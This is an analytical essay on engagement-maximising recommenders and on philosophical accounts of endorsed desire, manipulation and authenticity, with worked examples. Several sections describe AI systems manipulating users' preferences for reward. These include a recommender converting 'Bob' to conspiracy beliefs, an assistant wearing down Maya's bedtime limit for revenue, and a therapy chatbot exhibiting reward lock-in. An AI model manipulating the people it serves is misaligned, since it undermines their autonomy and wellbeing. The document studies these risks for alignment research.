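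In Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison, the party host also serves salad. Potato chips are hard to stop eating and not very nourishing, so a host who chooses them by how much people eat may end up with chips that are even less healthy. Salad is nourishing and easier to stop eating, so if guests eat more of it, that is probably because it is better. The host can refill the salad bowl without worry but has reason to be more careful with chips, though not necessarily to stop serving them.

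Much online content probably lies between the two. Suppose that the more moreish videos are also slightly more enjoyable, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, with *q* and *W* as before. As *p* rises from 0 to 0.5, Maya's utility rises from 5 to 6. It then falls to 4.2 at *p* = 0.8 and to zero at about *p* = 0.9, where the average session reaches 18.6 videos. Engagement grows throughout, so it is a good guide to her utility up to *p* = 0.5 and a bad one after that. At *p* = 0.5, Maya still watches one unwanted video per session on average, so the company would make her worse off if it tried to eliminate all the viewing she regrets.

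Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed that maximises engagement can be worse for the user than the best available feed only if it is more moreish, or has both a longer span and a lower value per item. The longer span can do harm even when the user has no inner conflict. Suppose Maya wants to clean the rust off some garden shears and never acts on impulse (*p* = 0). With clear tutorials (*q* = 0.5, *v* = 5), she watches two videos on average and gets a utility of 8. With a padded series (*q* = 0.9, *v* = 1.5), she watches ten on average and gets a utility of 5. The company therefore gets more engagement from the series that is worse for her.

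Conversely, engagement is a sound guide when no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. If *p* never exceeds α, and *v* always stays within β of some value *v*₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

$$
2\beta \, E[T_{\text{best}}] + \frac{\alpha (v_0 + \beta)}{1-\alpha}
$$

compared with the best feed, where *T*<sub>best</sub> is the session length under that feed. With α = 0.1, β = 0.05, *v*₀ = 1.5 and a best session of ten videos, the loss is at most 1.17, out of a utility of around 5. Most of that comes from the small differences in value, which add up over ten videos.

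A company can look for signs of which kind of content it has. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. If people often leave straight after a suggested break, many of them had probably had enough already. Longer sessions combined with fewer users are also a bad sign. If surveys show that satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

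The number of thumbnails on the screen also matters. If there are ten, each with a 10% chance of appealing to Maya's impulsive system, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Showing more options gives her better videos to choose from, but it also makes a considered choice less likely.

All of these inferences rest on an assumption about how autoplay, breaks or thumbnails affect people. Kleinberg and colleagues say the designer has to supply that assumption because data alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof similarly implies that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

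### Extensions and partial tests

The Kleinberg model explains how long Maya watches but not what she picks. Anwar and colleagues presented a model of that choice at a conference on recommender systems in September 2025. It gives each item two scores for each user: enrichment, the benefit the user gets from it, and temptation, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and one of the options is outside the platform.

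In a hypothetical case, Maya's choices on a streaming service reflect a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Restoration programme | 5 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Gossip on another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Sleep | 8 | 3 | 5.0 |

If Maya would otherwise read gossip, she will do so even if the service recommends the documentary, so it should offer the restoration programme instead. If she would otherwise sleep, the restoration programme makes her worse off, so the service should recommend nothing tempting. The right recommendation therefore depends on what she would otherwise do, which the service can hardly observe.

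Anwar and colleagues estimate the scores by assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one. Their method beat the alternatives in simulations and on MovieLens, a set of real film ratings, but neither test involved people using such a recommender. They also say their model suits services with a menu, such as Netflix, better than feeds in which each item takes only a moment, so it is a poorer fit for Maya's short videos.

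Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks whether users can train the algorithm themselves. In this model the forward-looking system decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive system decides how long to stay. The user can steer the algorithm by refusing tempting items, but each refusal costs her whatever she would have got from the item. Suppose a tempting video is worth 8 to Maya and a better one 10, and that the habits of other users push the algorithm towards the tempting one. Refusing pays only if she looks far enough ahead:

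$$
\text{horizon} > \frac{10}{10 - 8} = 5 \text{ recommendations}
$$

The better the second-best content is, the more foresight it takes to escape it. If the tempting video were worth 9, for example, she would have to look ten recommendations ahead.

Shirali then adds a button that takes the user a little effort to press and signals disinterest. If pressing it takes Maya 1 unit of effort, and people spend twice as long on tempting videos as on better ones, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. Because pressing the button takes effort, it partly avoids the objection that people can say what they want without giving anything up. The result is purely theoretical, though, and it assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them.

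Recent experiments bear on parts of the Kleinberg model but do not test all of it. In that model, breaks help by giving the forward-looking system a chance to take over. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a laboratory experiment with 84 people in which an app periodically interrupted short videos with the viewer's live image, a selfie, the viewer's name or a black screen. They report that such cues disrupted mindless viewing and helped people stop voluntarily. They had meant the black screen as a control, but it produced the greatest intention to use the app. Viewers could see themselves faintly reflected in it, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the interruption and how much from the reflection.

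*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared a pop-up with gradually increasing visual or haptic friction in a seven-day field study on four short-video platforms. People's responses varied with their capacity for self-regulation. This fits a remark by Kleinberg and colleagues that some people find nuts a problem and others don't, and it suggests that no single kind of break will suit everyone. Neither experiment measured *p*, *q*, *v* or *W*. Trials that compare engagement with stated preferences test more directly whether the two differ.

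The model's assumption that past viewing has no effect on Maya's parameters already looks doubtful. If it held, she would scroll exactly as before after a month away. But in a study that Morewedge and colleagues cite, people who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks used it 22% less afterwards and reported greater well-being. Morewedge and colleagues infer that part of the earlier use was habit. Habit also casts doubt on the model's implication that people stay away whenever a visit would leave them worse off, since Maya may open the app before she has considered whether she wants it.

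### Foresight without second-order volitions

Kleinberg and colleagues treat Maya's forward-looking preferences as her actual ones, and these are about videos, sleep and time. They count against moreish content only because unwanted videos take up time worth *W*, and none of them is about which desire should move her.

Even Frankfurt's wanton could have such a system. If Maya planned her evenings shrewdly but never cared which of her desires moved her, the model would fit her exactly, but she would have no second-order volition to respect. Two users with the same *p*, *q*, *v* and *W* would also get the same utility in the model, even if one hated being carried along by the next video and the other didn't mind. Only the first would resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

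On a Friday after a hard week, Maya might *want* to drift through whatever videos come up. The model assigns no value to the videos she watches after her forward-looking system has had enough, even if she is happy to let them play. On such a night, the pleasure of drifting seems to belong in *v*, which would mean she hasn't had enough yet. But then whoever sets the numbers has to know already that she endorses drifting.

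Later versions have the same gap. Anwar and colleagues say that enrichment can stand for stated preferences, long-term benefits or other values. A follower of Frankfurt could make it stand for what Maya wants to be moved by, but someone who cares only about her health could use the same equations. Shirali's model handles Fridays better because it lets a user's interests change between sessions. For example, the same person may want calm music while working and a favourite singer while relaxing. But the model still takes as given what each session is worth to the user.

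The Kleinberg model is more useful to someone who already knows that Maya rejects the pull of the next video. In the model, *p* is the thing to reduce, and a shorter session wouldn't prove that the change had worked, since Maya would also leave sooner if the videos got worse.

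## Endorsements produced by other people or by the system itself

In the Kleinberg model, the app changes what it shows Maya but never what she wants. Over a year, an app may also change what she wants, and so may the people around her. Suppose that next spring she deletes her 11 pm limit and says, sincerely, that she wants her urge to watch to determine how she spends her evenings. She now has a second-order volition in favour of watching. She might have formed it through long talks with her sister about what evenings are for, or because an assistant told her every night for six months that one more video does no harm. If someone or something else implanted the volition, it is not obvious that it should still determine which of her desires governs.

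### Ann, Beth and the deferential wife

The best-known example comes from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works very long hours because she values philosophy more than almost anything else. Her colleague Beth is equally gifted but has a fuller life and publishes less. Their dean secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any competing ones. Afterwards Beth is Ann's psychological twin. She wants to work, and when she thinks it over, she is glad that this desire moves her.

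By Frankfurt's test, Beth's desire to work is as much her own as Ann's is. Cyr calls Frankfurt's account "structuralist" because it makes free will depend on how a person's psychology is arranged when she acts. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2019) gives a counterexample in which a version of Beth wants to study and wants to want to. She meets Frankfurt's condition but doesn't seem responsible for what she does.

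Sripada writes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that philosophers mostly agree that victims of brainwashing seem unfree, whether or not they think freedom is compatible with determinism. They disagree about whether this is because the victim lacks ultimate control over her actions or because manipulation damages her psychological capacities. The second explanation fits crude brainwashing better than it fits Beth's case, since she reasons as well as Ann does. To apply it to Beth, its defenders would have to count the loss of her old values as damage.

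Thomas Hill's "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) describes a more realistic case, a woman devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job without giving much weight to her own friendships. She is happy and believes that this is a wife's proper role. Suppose her parents and teachers taught her to believe it. Unlike Beth, she had no earlier values to erase, and the people who taught her may have sincerely believed what they said.

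Her preference may also be *adaptive*, Jon Elster's term in *Sour Grapes* (1983) for a preference that has adjusted to the available options. The fox who can't reach the grapes, for example, decides that they are sour. She may likewise prefer the life she has because no other was open to her and wanting one would only have made her miserable.

### Conditions on how a desire arose

Gerald Dworkin responded, in essays from the 1970s onwards, by keeping Frankfurt's idea of identification and adding a condition he called *procedural independence*. A person is autonomous only if she came to identify with her motives without manipulation, deception, hypnotic suggestion or anything else that subverts her ability to reflect. Substantive independence, by contrast, means making one's own decisions. Someone who thinks carefully and then joins a religious order gives up much of her substantive independence,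 but she may have had full procedural independence when she chose to join. So on Dworkin's account, the wife's deference doesn't by itself disqualify her endorsement, but it would be disqualified if she came to it through manipulation or something similar.

It is difficult to say what "subverts" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an account that simply stipulates which influences interfere with a person's thinking doesn't explain why those influences threaten self-government and others don't. A sermon, an advertisement and a sister's teasing all change people without giving them an argument.

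John Christman tries to let the person herself decide. Roughly, he says in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) that a desire is autonomous if she wouldn't reject it on learning how it arose. His conditions are more exact:

1. She didn't resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
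3. Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

If Maya learned that her sister had talked her out of the bedtime, she probably wouldn't mind. If she learned that the company had trained the assistant to weaken her resolve because longer sessions earn more money, she might well be furious, in which case her new volition would fail the test.

Beth's case shows why Christman needs the second condition. If the dean confesses after the procedure, she may thank him, because she now values philosophy as Ann does and is glad to have lost her hobbies. A week earlier, she would have strongly objected. The wife's case is harder still, since a small child can't seriously resist her upbringing, and an adult who judges that upbringing uses standards she learned from it. Christman can say that the upbringing inhibited her reflection, but then he needs an independent view of what good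 reflection requires, much as Dworkin does.

### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt rejects all such conditions. Talbert (2009) reports in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that Frankfurt insists a person is responsible for her actions if she has the right higher-order attitudes to the desires that move her, even if others have manipulated her psychology by the most invasive means. His reason is that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. Ann, for example, didn't choose the parents and teachers who made her love philosophy.

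Frankfurt distinguishes two kinds of manipulator in "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975). If a neurologist produces each of a man's thoughts and movements by a separate intervention, the man is a puppet. If the neurologist gives him a stable character and then leaves him alone, he can act freely from that character. Beth is in the second position. An app that adjusts its feed to Maya every night is in between, because it never stops intervening but controls only what she sees.

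Frankfurt has to accept that the dean succeeded in making the desire to work Beth's own. Likewise, if a company changed its users' second-order volitions thoroughly enough, the resulting desires would be the users' own. Frankfurt can still say that the dean wronged Beth, since it can be wrong to give someone a new character even if the character is then hers. But he can't say that this wrong makes her new endorsement any less authoritative.

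His opponents, whom Talbert calls historicists, must also accept an awkward conclusion, that two people with the same psychology can do the same thing in the same way while only one of them is fully responsible. Some historicists require a person to have contributed to her own development. This could mean that no one is fully responsible, because a person's earliest contributions came from traits she did nothing to create. Others require only the absence of certain influences, and they need a principled list of those influences.

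It is also unclear what should govern Beth's actions if her new volitions have no authority. The brainwashers erased her old values, so she can't simply go back to them. If her friends had the procedure reversed without asking her, they would be doing to her what the dean did.

Talbert defends Frankfurt's conclusion using a nastier case from Mele, in which Beth becomes a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, Talbert thinks the victim can reasonably blame her, because blame responds to ill will and Beth's ill will is real wherever it came from. He also suggests asking whether a person treats a desire as a reason, instead of asking which higher-order desires she has. There is then less reason to raise the historicist's question about where higher-order desires got their authority.

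This argument is persuasive about blame, but it doesn't apply to authority. The victim wants to know Beth's attitude toward him, and her history doesn't change that attitude. But suppose Beth asks an old friend to help sell her piano so that she can work on Sundays too. The friend has to decide whether to help. He can agree that the new Beth really wants this and still hesitate because he knows about the dean.

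Another possibility is that the past matters only through what it leaves a person able to do now. Talbert mentions Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, the son of a vicious dictator, whose upbringing has left him unable to recognise that his cruelty is wrong. For Wolf, that inability excuses him, and his history merely explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes accounts on which indoctrination is a threat because it takes away the ability to question one's own attitudes, and others on which people need enough self-respect and self-trust to form a point of view of their own. On either kind of account, one would ask whether Hill's wife can seriously imagine refusing her husband, and whether she thinks her own interests matter enough to consider it. (In Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, the missing element is a form of freedom called "social autonomy", which is meant to explain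 both ordinary indoctrination and the fanciful cases.)

This accounts for JoJo and perhaps the wife, but not Beth, whose abilities are intact. In her case, how she came to want to work seems to matter in itself. Frankfurt may be right that the desire is now her own, but someone deciding whether to help her act on it still has reason to consider who put it there and why.

### Welcome and unwelcome changes

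A recommender can have an incentive like the dean's without anyone intending it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system that predicts users' behavior can improve its predictions by making the users more predictable. The data may not show whether this has happened. If the app predicts Maya's behavior better in October than in April, it may have learned more about her, she may have changed for other reasons, or the app may have changed her.

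Ashton and Franklin discuss three technical remedies:

- Tom Everitt and colleagues would have the system serve the preferences the user would have had if she had never used it. It then gains nothing by changing her actual ones.
- Micah Carroll and colleagues, in a paper from 2022, penalise "unnatural" shifts in preference. They count a shift as natural if random recommendations would also have produced it.
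- Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues stop the algorithm from using a change in preference as a means to its objective.

All three look at what caused the change, and Ashton and Franklin think that isn't enough, because people welcome some of the changes that a recommender causes. Suppose the cleaver videos lead Maya to Japanese joinery, and she is thrilled to have discovered it. Random recommendations would hardly have taken her there, so the second remedy would penalise the app for one of the best things it did for her. Ashton and Franklin conclude that only her meta-preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They combine the two levels in a table, to which these examples add Maya:

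| | She likes something | She dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| She likes having that preference | "Righteous pleasure": she loves joinery and is glad she does | "Righteous hatred": she can't stand cruel pranks and is glad she can't |
| She dislikes having that preference | "Guilty pleasure": she enjoys celebrity gossip and wishes she didn't | "Guilty hatred": she dislikes exercise and wishes she didn't |

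Ashton and Franklin note that having a guilty pleasure doesn't imply wanting to lose it in future, so the preferences in the bottom row aren't necessarily ones the app should remove. The table also doesn't show which of these preferences the user wants to act on. Ashton and Franklin use a separate term, "conative preferences", for preferences about one's future preferences. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom cookery. They think it would be bad for a recommender to change someone's preferences against such a wish or to keep the person from fulfilling it.

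People also care how a change comes about. Maya might be happy to lose interest in gossip after reading a book about the people it hurts, but object if the app produced the same result by quietly making the gossip duller. Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes "preference-change preferences". They cite Colburn's argument that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because it prevents people from understanding why they have their preferences. Ashton and Franklin define manipulation as deliberate change by an outside party, without the target's permission and in a way that reduces her autonomy. They don't think secrecy is essential, so Maya could be manipulated even while understanding exactly how it works.

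Preference-change preferences are historical conditions that the user sets for herself. Dworkin has to say which influences are legitimate for everyone, whereas Maya can accept her sister's teasing and refuse the assistant's. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user should respect her choices by asking before showing it, as film classifications warn viewers about a film's contents. It could also tell her which preferences it has inferred. If it had inferred a taste for 1970s musicals from a few odd evenings, she could reply that those evenings were an anomaly.

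Ashton and Franklin admit that none of this would make manipulation impossible. A recommender could target users' meta-preferences and "thereby legitimately change their preferences". A system that first persuaded Maya to approve of late nights could then encourage them with her full consent. Ashton and Franklin say nobody knows how easy this would be, but they think meta-preferences are relatively stable. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without affecting her wish to be healthy, whereas it may take something like a chronic illness to change that wish. This stability offers some protection, but it may offer less against a system that, unlike a restaurant, talks to someone every night for a year and adjusts what it says to her replies.

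Ashton and Franklin are right that causal analysis alone can't identify welcome changes, but neither can meta-preferences alone once the system can influence them. Relying on the meta-preferences Maya had before the influence began would give her earlier self authority over her later one, even though the earlier self is sometimes mistaken.

### Bob's two selves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses this problem mathematically. The usual model of an AI system that acts step by step is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. The paper adds a variable *θ* for the person's cognitive state, which covers whatever affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.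 Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change *θ*.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. Natural Bob never wants to see them, even if he were to become a believer. Bob the believer always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing. Natural Bob scores each showing at −100 and the believer scores it at +100. If doing nothing is worth zero to both of them, ten rounds come out like this:

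| Whose score counts | Show them every time | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob the believer | +1,000 | 0 |
| Whichever Bob is present in each round | +800 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous", because no behaviour is best by the standards of every self the person could become. The second and third rows both favour turning Bob into a believer. In the third, the first showing subtracts 100 and each of the other nine adds 100, so influencing him produces a net gain in any session of three rounds or more.

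Two ways of totalling the rewards over *H* rounds correspond to common ways of building systems. Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the system's action in round *t*:

$$
U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t)
$$

The first uses whatever judgement Bob has at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over many steps do roughly this, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. The second uses only the judgement Bob had at the start. It removes the reward for converting natural Bob, but if the developer collected Bob's preferences while he was a believer, the system would keep him a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns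 of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them without it.

We can't use Frankfurt's test to choose between the two Bobs, just as we couldn't use it to rank Maya's breakfast volition against the one she had at 11:40. We can't use the numbers in the table either. Suppose Daniel, who is learning Portuguese, hates grammar exercises and would reject any amount of them, but would come to love them if the app kept setting them. The same table would describe him, but many people would now side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues say that changing the story in this way can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. Which self counts must therefore depend on something outside the reward functions, and the historicists would say it depends on how the change came about.

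Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people with changing preferences. Each either risked encouraging undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious definitions allows only behaviour that scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function, so inaction is always allowed. This definition protects natural Bob, but it would also forbid Daniel's exercises.

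The argument is about what a training objective rewards, and its examples are deliberately small, so it doesn't show how often real systems change people in this way. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite their result, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self matters.

### Limits on a system's influence

A more recent proposal lets the system influence preferences but restricts how. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, presented at a workshop in January 2026, divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. They put Frankfurt's higher-order preferences in the identity layer. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over a whole history of interaction, subject to five constraints that they call meta-preferences:

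- *Inner coherence*: the layers should not stay in serious conflict.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end, the person should not reject what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: the system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors behind her preferences should not grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

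The designers impose these whether or not the user has them, so they are not meta-preferences in the ordinary sense. The first two are also easy to satisfy in the wrong way. An assistant could make Maya more coherent by persuading her to stop caring about sleep, since her layers of preference would then agree. Kanwal and Tran judge reflective endorsement by her final preferences, so a system that had successfully changed those preferences would pass the test, just as Bob the believer would approve of everything that made him a believer.

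The other constraints therefore have to do most of the protecting. Epistemic integrity rules out Bob's conversion if the conspiracy theories are false, but it says nothing about changes of taste. Bounded influence applies to both. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance *d* between the preferences expected under the system's policy *π* and those expected under a baseline policy *π*₀, and limit both the distance at each time and the total:

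$$
\Delta_t = d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B
$$

They describe the first limit as a limit on speed, but as written it caps how far Maya is from the baseline. Suppose she would otherwise keep giving sleep a weight of 0.60, and the cap is 0.05. A system that cut the weight to 0.55 in one evening would stay within the cap, but a system that lowered it more slowly, by 0.01 an evening, would exceed the cap on the sixth evening.

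The baseline is harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran say that comparison with no intervention is a reasonable way to limit manipulation, but not when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. If the baseline is no intervention, helping Hill's wife to take her own interests seriously would count as influence to be limited. A different baseline would allow it, but someone has to decide that her present preferences are the distorted ones. Kanwal and Tran offer the framework as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to settle.

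### Counsel and manipulation

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that anyone will find a precise definition of manipulation to put into such a system. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we ordinarily trace the action back to Bob's will and treat Ahmed as his instrument. Byrnes thinks this way of tracing causes assumes that a person's will has no causes of its own. He argues that nothing in the world is like that, so the distinction between manipulation and other influence has no firm basis. He adds that people tend to say "counsel" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't.

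He then considers several replacements. One could compare what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but even true information can change what people want. One could try to minimise the AI's impact, but good advice can have as large an impact as brainwashing. He thinks it more promising to compare her with an ideally reflective version of herself, though he has no idea how to train that aim into the kind of AI he studies. An AI could also learn from human judgements about which influences are good, but it could gradually shift those judgements.

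Byrnes may be asking too much of the ordinary concept. Dworkin and Christman don't assume an uncaused will, and we can judge that Bob lied without assuming one. If an app labels a forty-minute video as four minutes long, it gives Maya a false belief and uses it to keep her watching, whatever the truth about free will. But looking for false beliefs identifies only the clearest cases. When the assistant cheerfully tells her every night that one more video does no harm, it may be saying nothing false, and Dworkin would still have to explain why that subverts her reflection while her sister's teasing doesn't.

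Byrnes also discusses an AI that gives people information without trying to influence what they end up wanting. He says this fits ordinary intuitions quite well, but rejects it because he wants future AI to explain difficult discoveries and doubts that it could do so without caring whether people understood. He thinks beliefs and desires are too entangled for an AI to try to influence one without affecting the other.

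That objection is much weaker for Maya's app, which doesn't have to explain difficult discoveries. The company could train its assistant by rewarding it when she finds what she asked for, but not when she stays longer or drops the 11 pm limit. The assistant might still change what she wants by accident, but it would no longer have the dean's reason for doing so.

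## Finding out which preferences a person endorses

Even an assistant with no reason to change what Maya wants has to find out what she wants, and her viewing record alone isn't enough to determine that. Doctors face a similar difficulty when a patient makes a choice that seems out of character. The philosopher Jesper Ahlin uses such cases to argue that no observer can reliably tell whether a desire is really a person's own.

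### Anna's refusal

Ahlin (2017), in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires*, imagines Anna, a young ballet dancer. She has moved across the country for her training and given up relationships for her career, and her friends say that she loves dancing "more than anything else". She badly injures her leg and refuses a minor operation, although without it she risks an amputation that would end her career. She understands the facts and reasons clearly, no illness affects her judgement, and nobody is pressuring her. Her doctor thinks the refusal is out of character and wonders whether it should count.

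Ahlin sorts theories of authenticity into three groups and asks what the doctor would have to observe in order to apply each of them.

Frankfurt's theory is among those that judge a desire's authenticity by whether the person endorses it. In Ahlin's version of the idea, Anna's desire is authentic if she would endorse her reasons for having it once she fully knew them. If this informed state of mind is only hypothetical, nothing the doctor observes could confirm or refute a claim about it. If Anna must actually enter it, the doctor has to establish that she has done so and that she then endorses the desire. Ahlin thinks this would take brain imaging that doesn't yet exist and a much better psychological understanding of endorsement.

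Other theories look at where a desire came from. The doctor would have to find out when Anna's wish to refuse developed and whether she controlled the process. This would probably require deep psychological analysis and interviews with people who knew her at the time, and Anna would have to consent to both first.

According to theories in the last group, a desire is authentic if it fits the rest of the person. To apply them, the doctor would need a complete list of Anna's desires, including those she will have in situations nobody has foreseen. A shorter list would be more practical, but whoever shortens it has to decide which desires don't matter. Even a full list would show only that the refusal clashes with the career, and it might be the career that was never really Anna's. Ahlin gives the example of a woman who surprises everyone close to her by revealing that she is gay. Her attraction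 to women doesn't fit what she had shown of herself before, but few people would call it inauthentic for that reason. An outsider who tries to apply Arpaly and Schroeder's standard of integration has the same problem.

Zürcher, Elger and Trachsel (2019), in *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity*, defend Frankfurt against this argument. They think a well-conducted conversation can show well enough that a patient has taken a reflective position, and that it would be absurd to overrule it on the basis of a brain scan. Their example is a patient who needs surgery but has a phobia of general anaesthesia and knows the fear is irrational. The patient will give a well-informed refusal if the doctor asks only what they want done, but if the doctor also asks what they want their *will* to be, they may say that they want to get well and don't want fear to determine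 their decision.

They are right that a scan isn't necessary, since we believe people who say they are in pain without looking inside their heads. But in a conversation the doctor has only the patient's own account, and the patient may not know why she wants something, or may say what she thinks the doctor hopes to hear. So Ahlin seems to have shown that every test of endorsement is fallible, and how much that matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If Anna's doctor guesses wrongly, a surgeon may operate on her against her will. If a recommender wrongly predicts that Maya would rather see the birthday clip, she scrolls past it. Locking her out of the app would require stronger evidence than showing her a clip, but less than operating on Anna.

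Ahlin still thinks a surprising refusal may give the doctor good reason to check that Anna has understood her situation, explain it differently, or have a colleague confirm the information. An assistant could do something similar when Maya asks for something that seems unlike her.

### Reasons to suspect a desire

Ahlin (2018), in *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?*, proposes a weaker test. An observer may judge a desire inauthentic if there is sufficient reason to believe that the person would, on informed and critical reflection, disapprove of having it. Every desire counts as the person's own until there is evidence against it. Ahlin accepts that the observer will miss some inauthentic desires this way. He thinks that signs of disapproval are easier to spot than signs of approval, and that taking people seriously means assuming at the outset that their desires are authentic.

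To find out what counts as sufficient reason, he begins with a real case he regards as beyond dispute. A brain tumour caused a 40-year-old man to develop a sexual interest in children. The interest disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and came back when the tumour did. The man went through medical treatment and a programme for sexual addiction so that he could return to his family. Two features seem to matter: the desire had a cause that was abnormal for him, and it clashed badly with the identity he had built over the years.

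Neither an unusual cause nor a clash with the person's past is enough by itself to show that the person rejects a desire. A tumour might cause a craving for sugar in someone who has always had one, and he might not mind. A desire with no unusual cause might surface late in life and clash with everything before it. Even together, the two features can mislead. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman of 90 who had always been shy but, since about her 88th birthday, had felt energetic and started flirting with young men. She correctly suspected that an old syphilis infection had reached her brain. She asked her doctors to stop it getting worse but not to cure it, because she was enjoying herself.

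Ahlin therefore restricts his test to people known to want to live by the prevailing social and moral standards, and to desires that are seriously undesirable by those standards. Because the person must accept the standards, this restriction gives some protection against the tendency, seen in the true-self experiments, to treat other people's desires as not really their own because we dislike them.

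Maya's urge to watch restoration videos has ordinary causes and fits a lifelong interest, and nobody thinks such videos are seriously wrong. By these criteria, the app should presume that the urge is authentic. It should presume the same of her wish for sleep, so the presumption doesn't settle which of the two she wants to act on tonight.

Ahlin doesn't claim that his two indicators are the only evidence. If Maya has calmly said that she doesn't want her evenings governed by the urge, that is a better reason to discount it than anything an observer could infer from its causes. This also suggests that a designer could have the app take her requests at face value by default and concentrate on signs that she disowns one of them.

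### Two questions about an article

The simplest way to get evidence of which preferences a person endorses is to ask them. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built one recommender from what people said they actually wanted to read and another from what they said they ideally wanted to read.

They began with a training study. They recruited 1,000 people and kept the 898 who passed every attention check. Each participant saw 52 social-media posts linking to news articles and said how likely they were to read each article now and how likely they were to save it for later. They also answered two questions about each article on a 100-point scale:

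- "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?"
- "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

The researchers chose ten articles for the large gap between the two answers. They then trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of those ten articles from the person's responses to the other 42.

In the preregistered main study, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 posts and then received a recommendation from the set of ten. They were randomly assigned to receive the article the model predicted they would actually most want to read, the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or one picked at random. Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than the random one on every measure.

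The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the two tailored groups for whom the two models picked different articles. For many others the models picked the same article, so comparing the groups would have revealed nothing about them. People could choose to read the recommended article or a random one from the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so that the later ratings wouldn't come only from people who had chosen it.

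| Measure (ratings from 1 to 7) | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
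| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Khambatta and colleagues had registered eleven predictions, and ten came true. The exception was that people who received their actual-preference article weren't more likely to say they would read similar articles in future.

The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. So people can enjoy the scandal more and still think the tips were a better use of their time. A company that counted only clicks would conclude that the scandal was the better recommendation.

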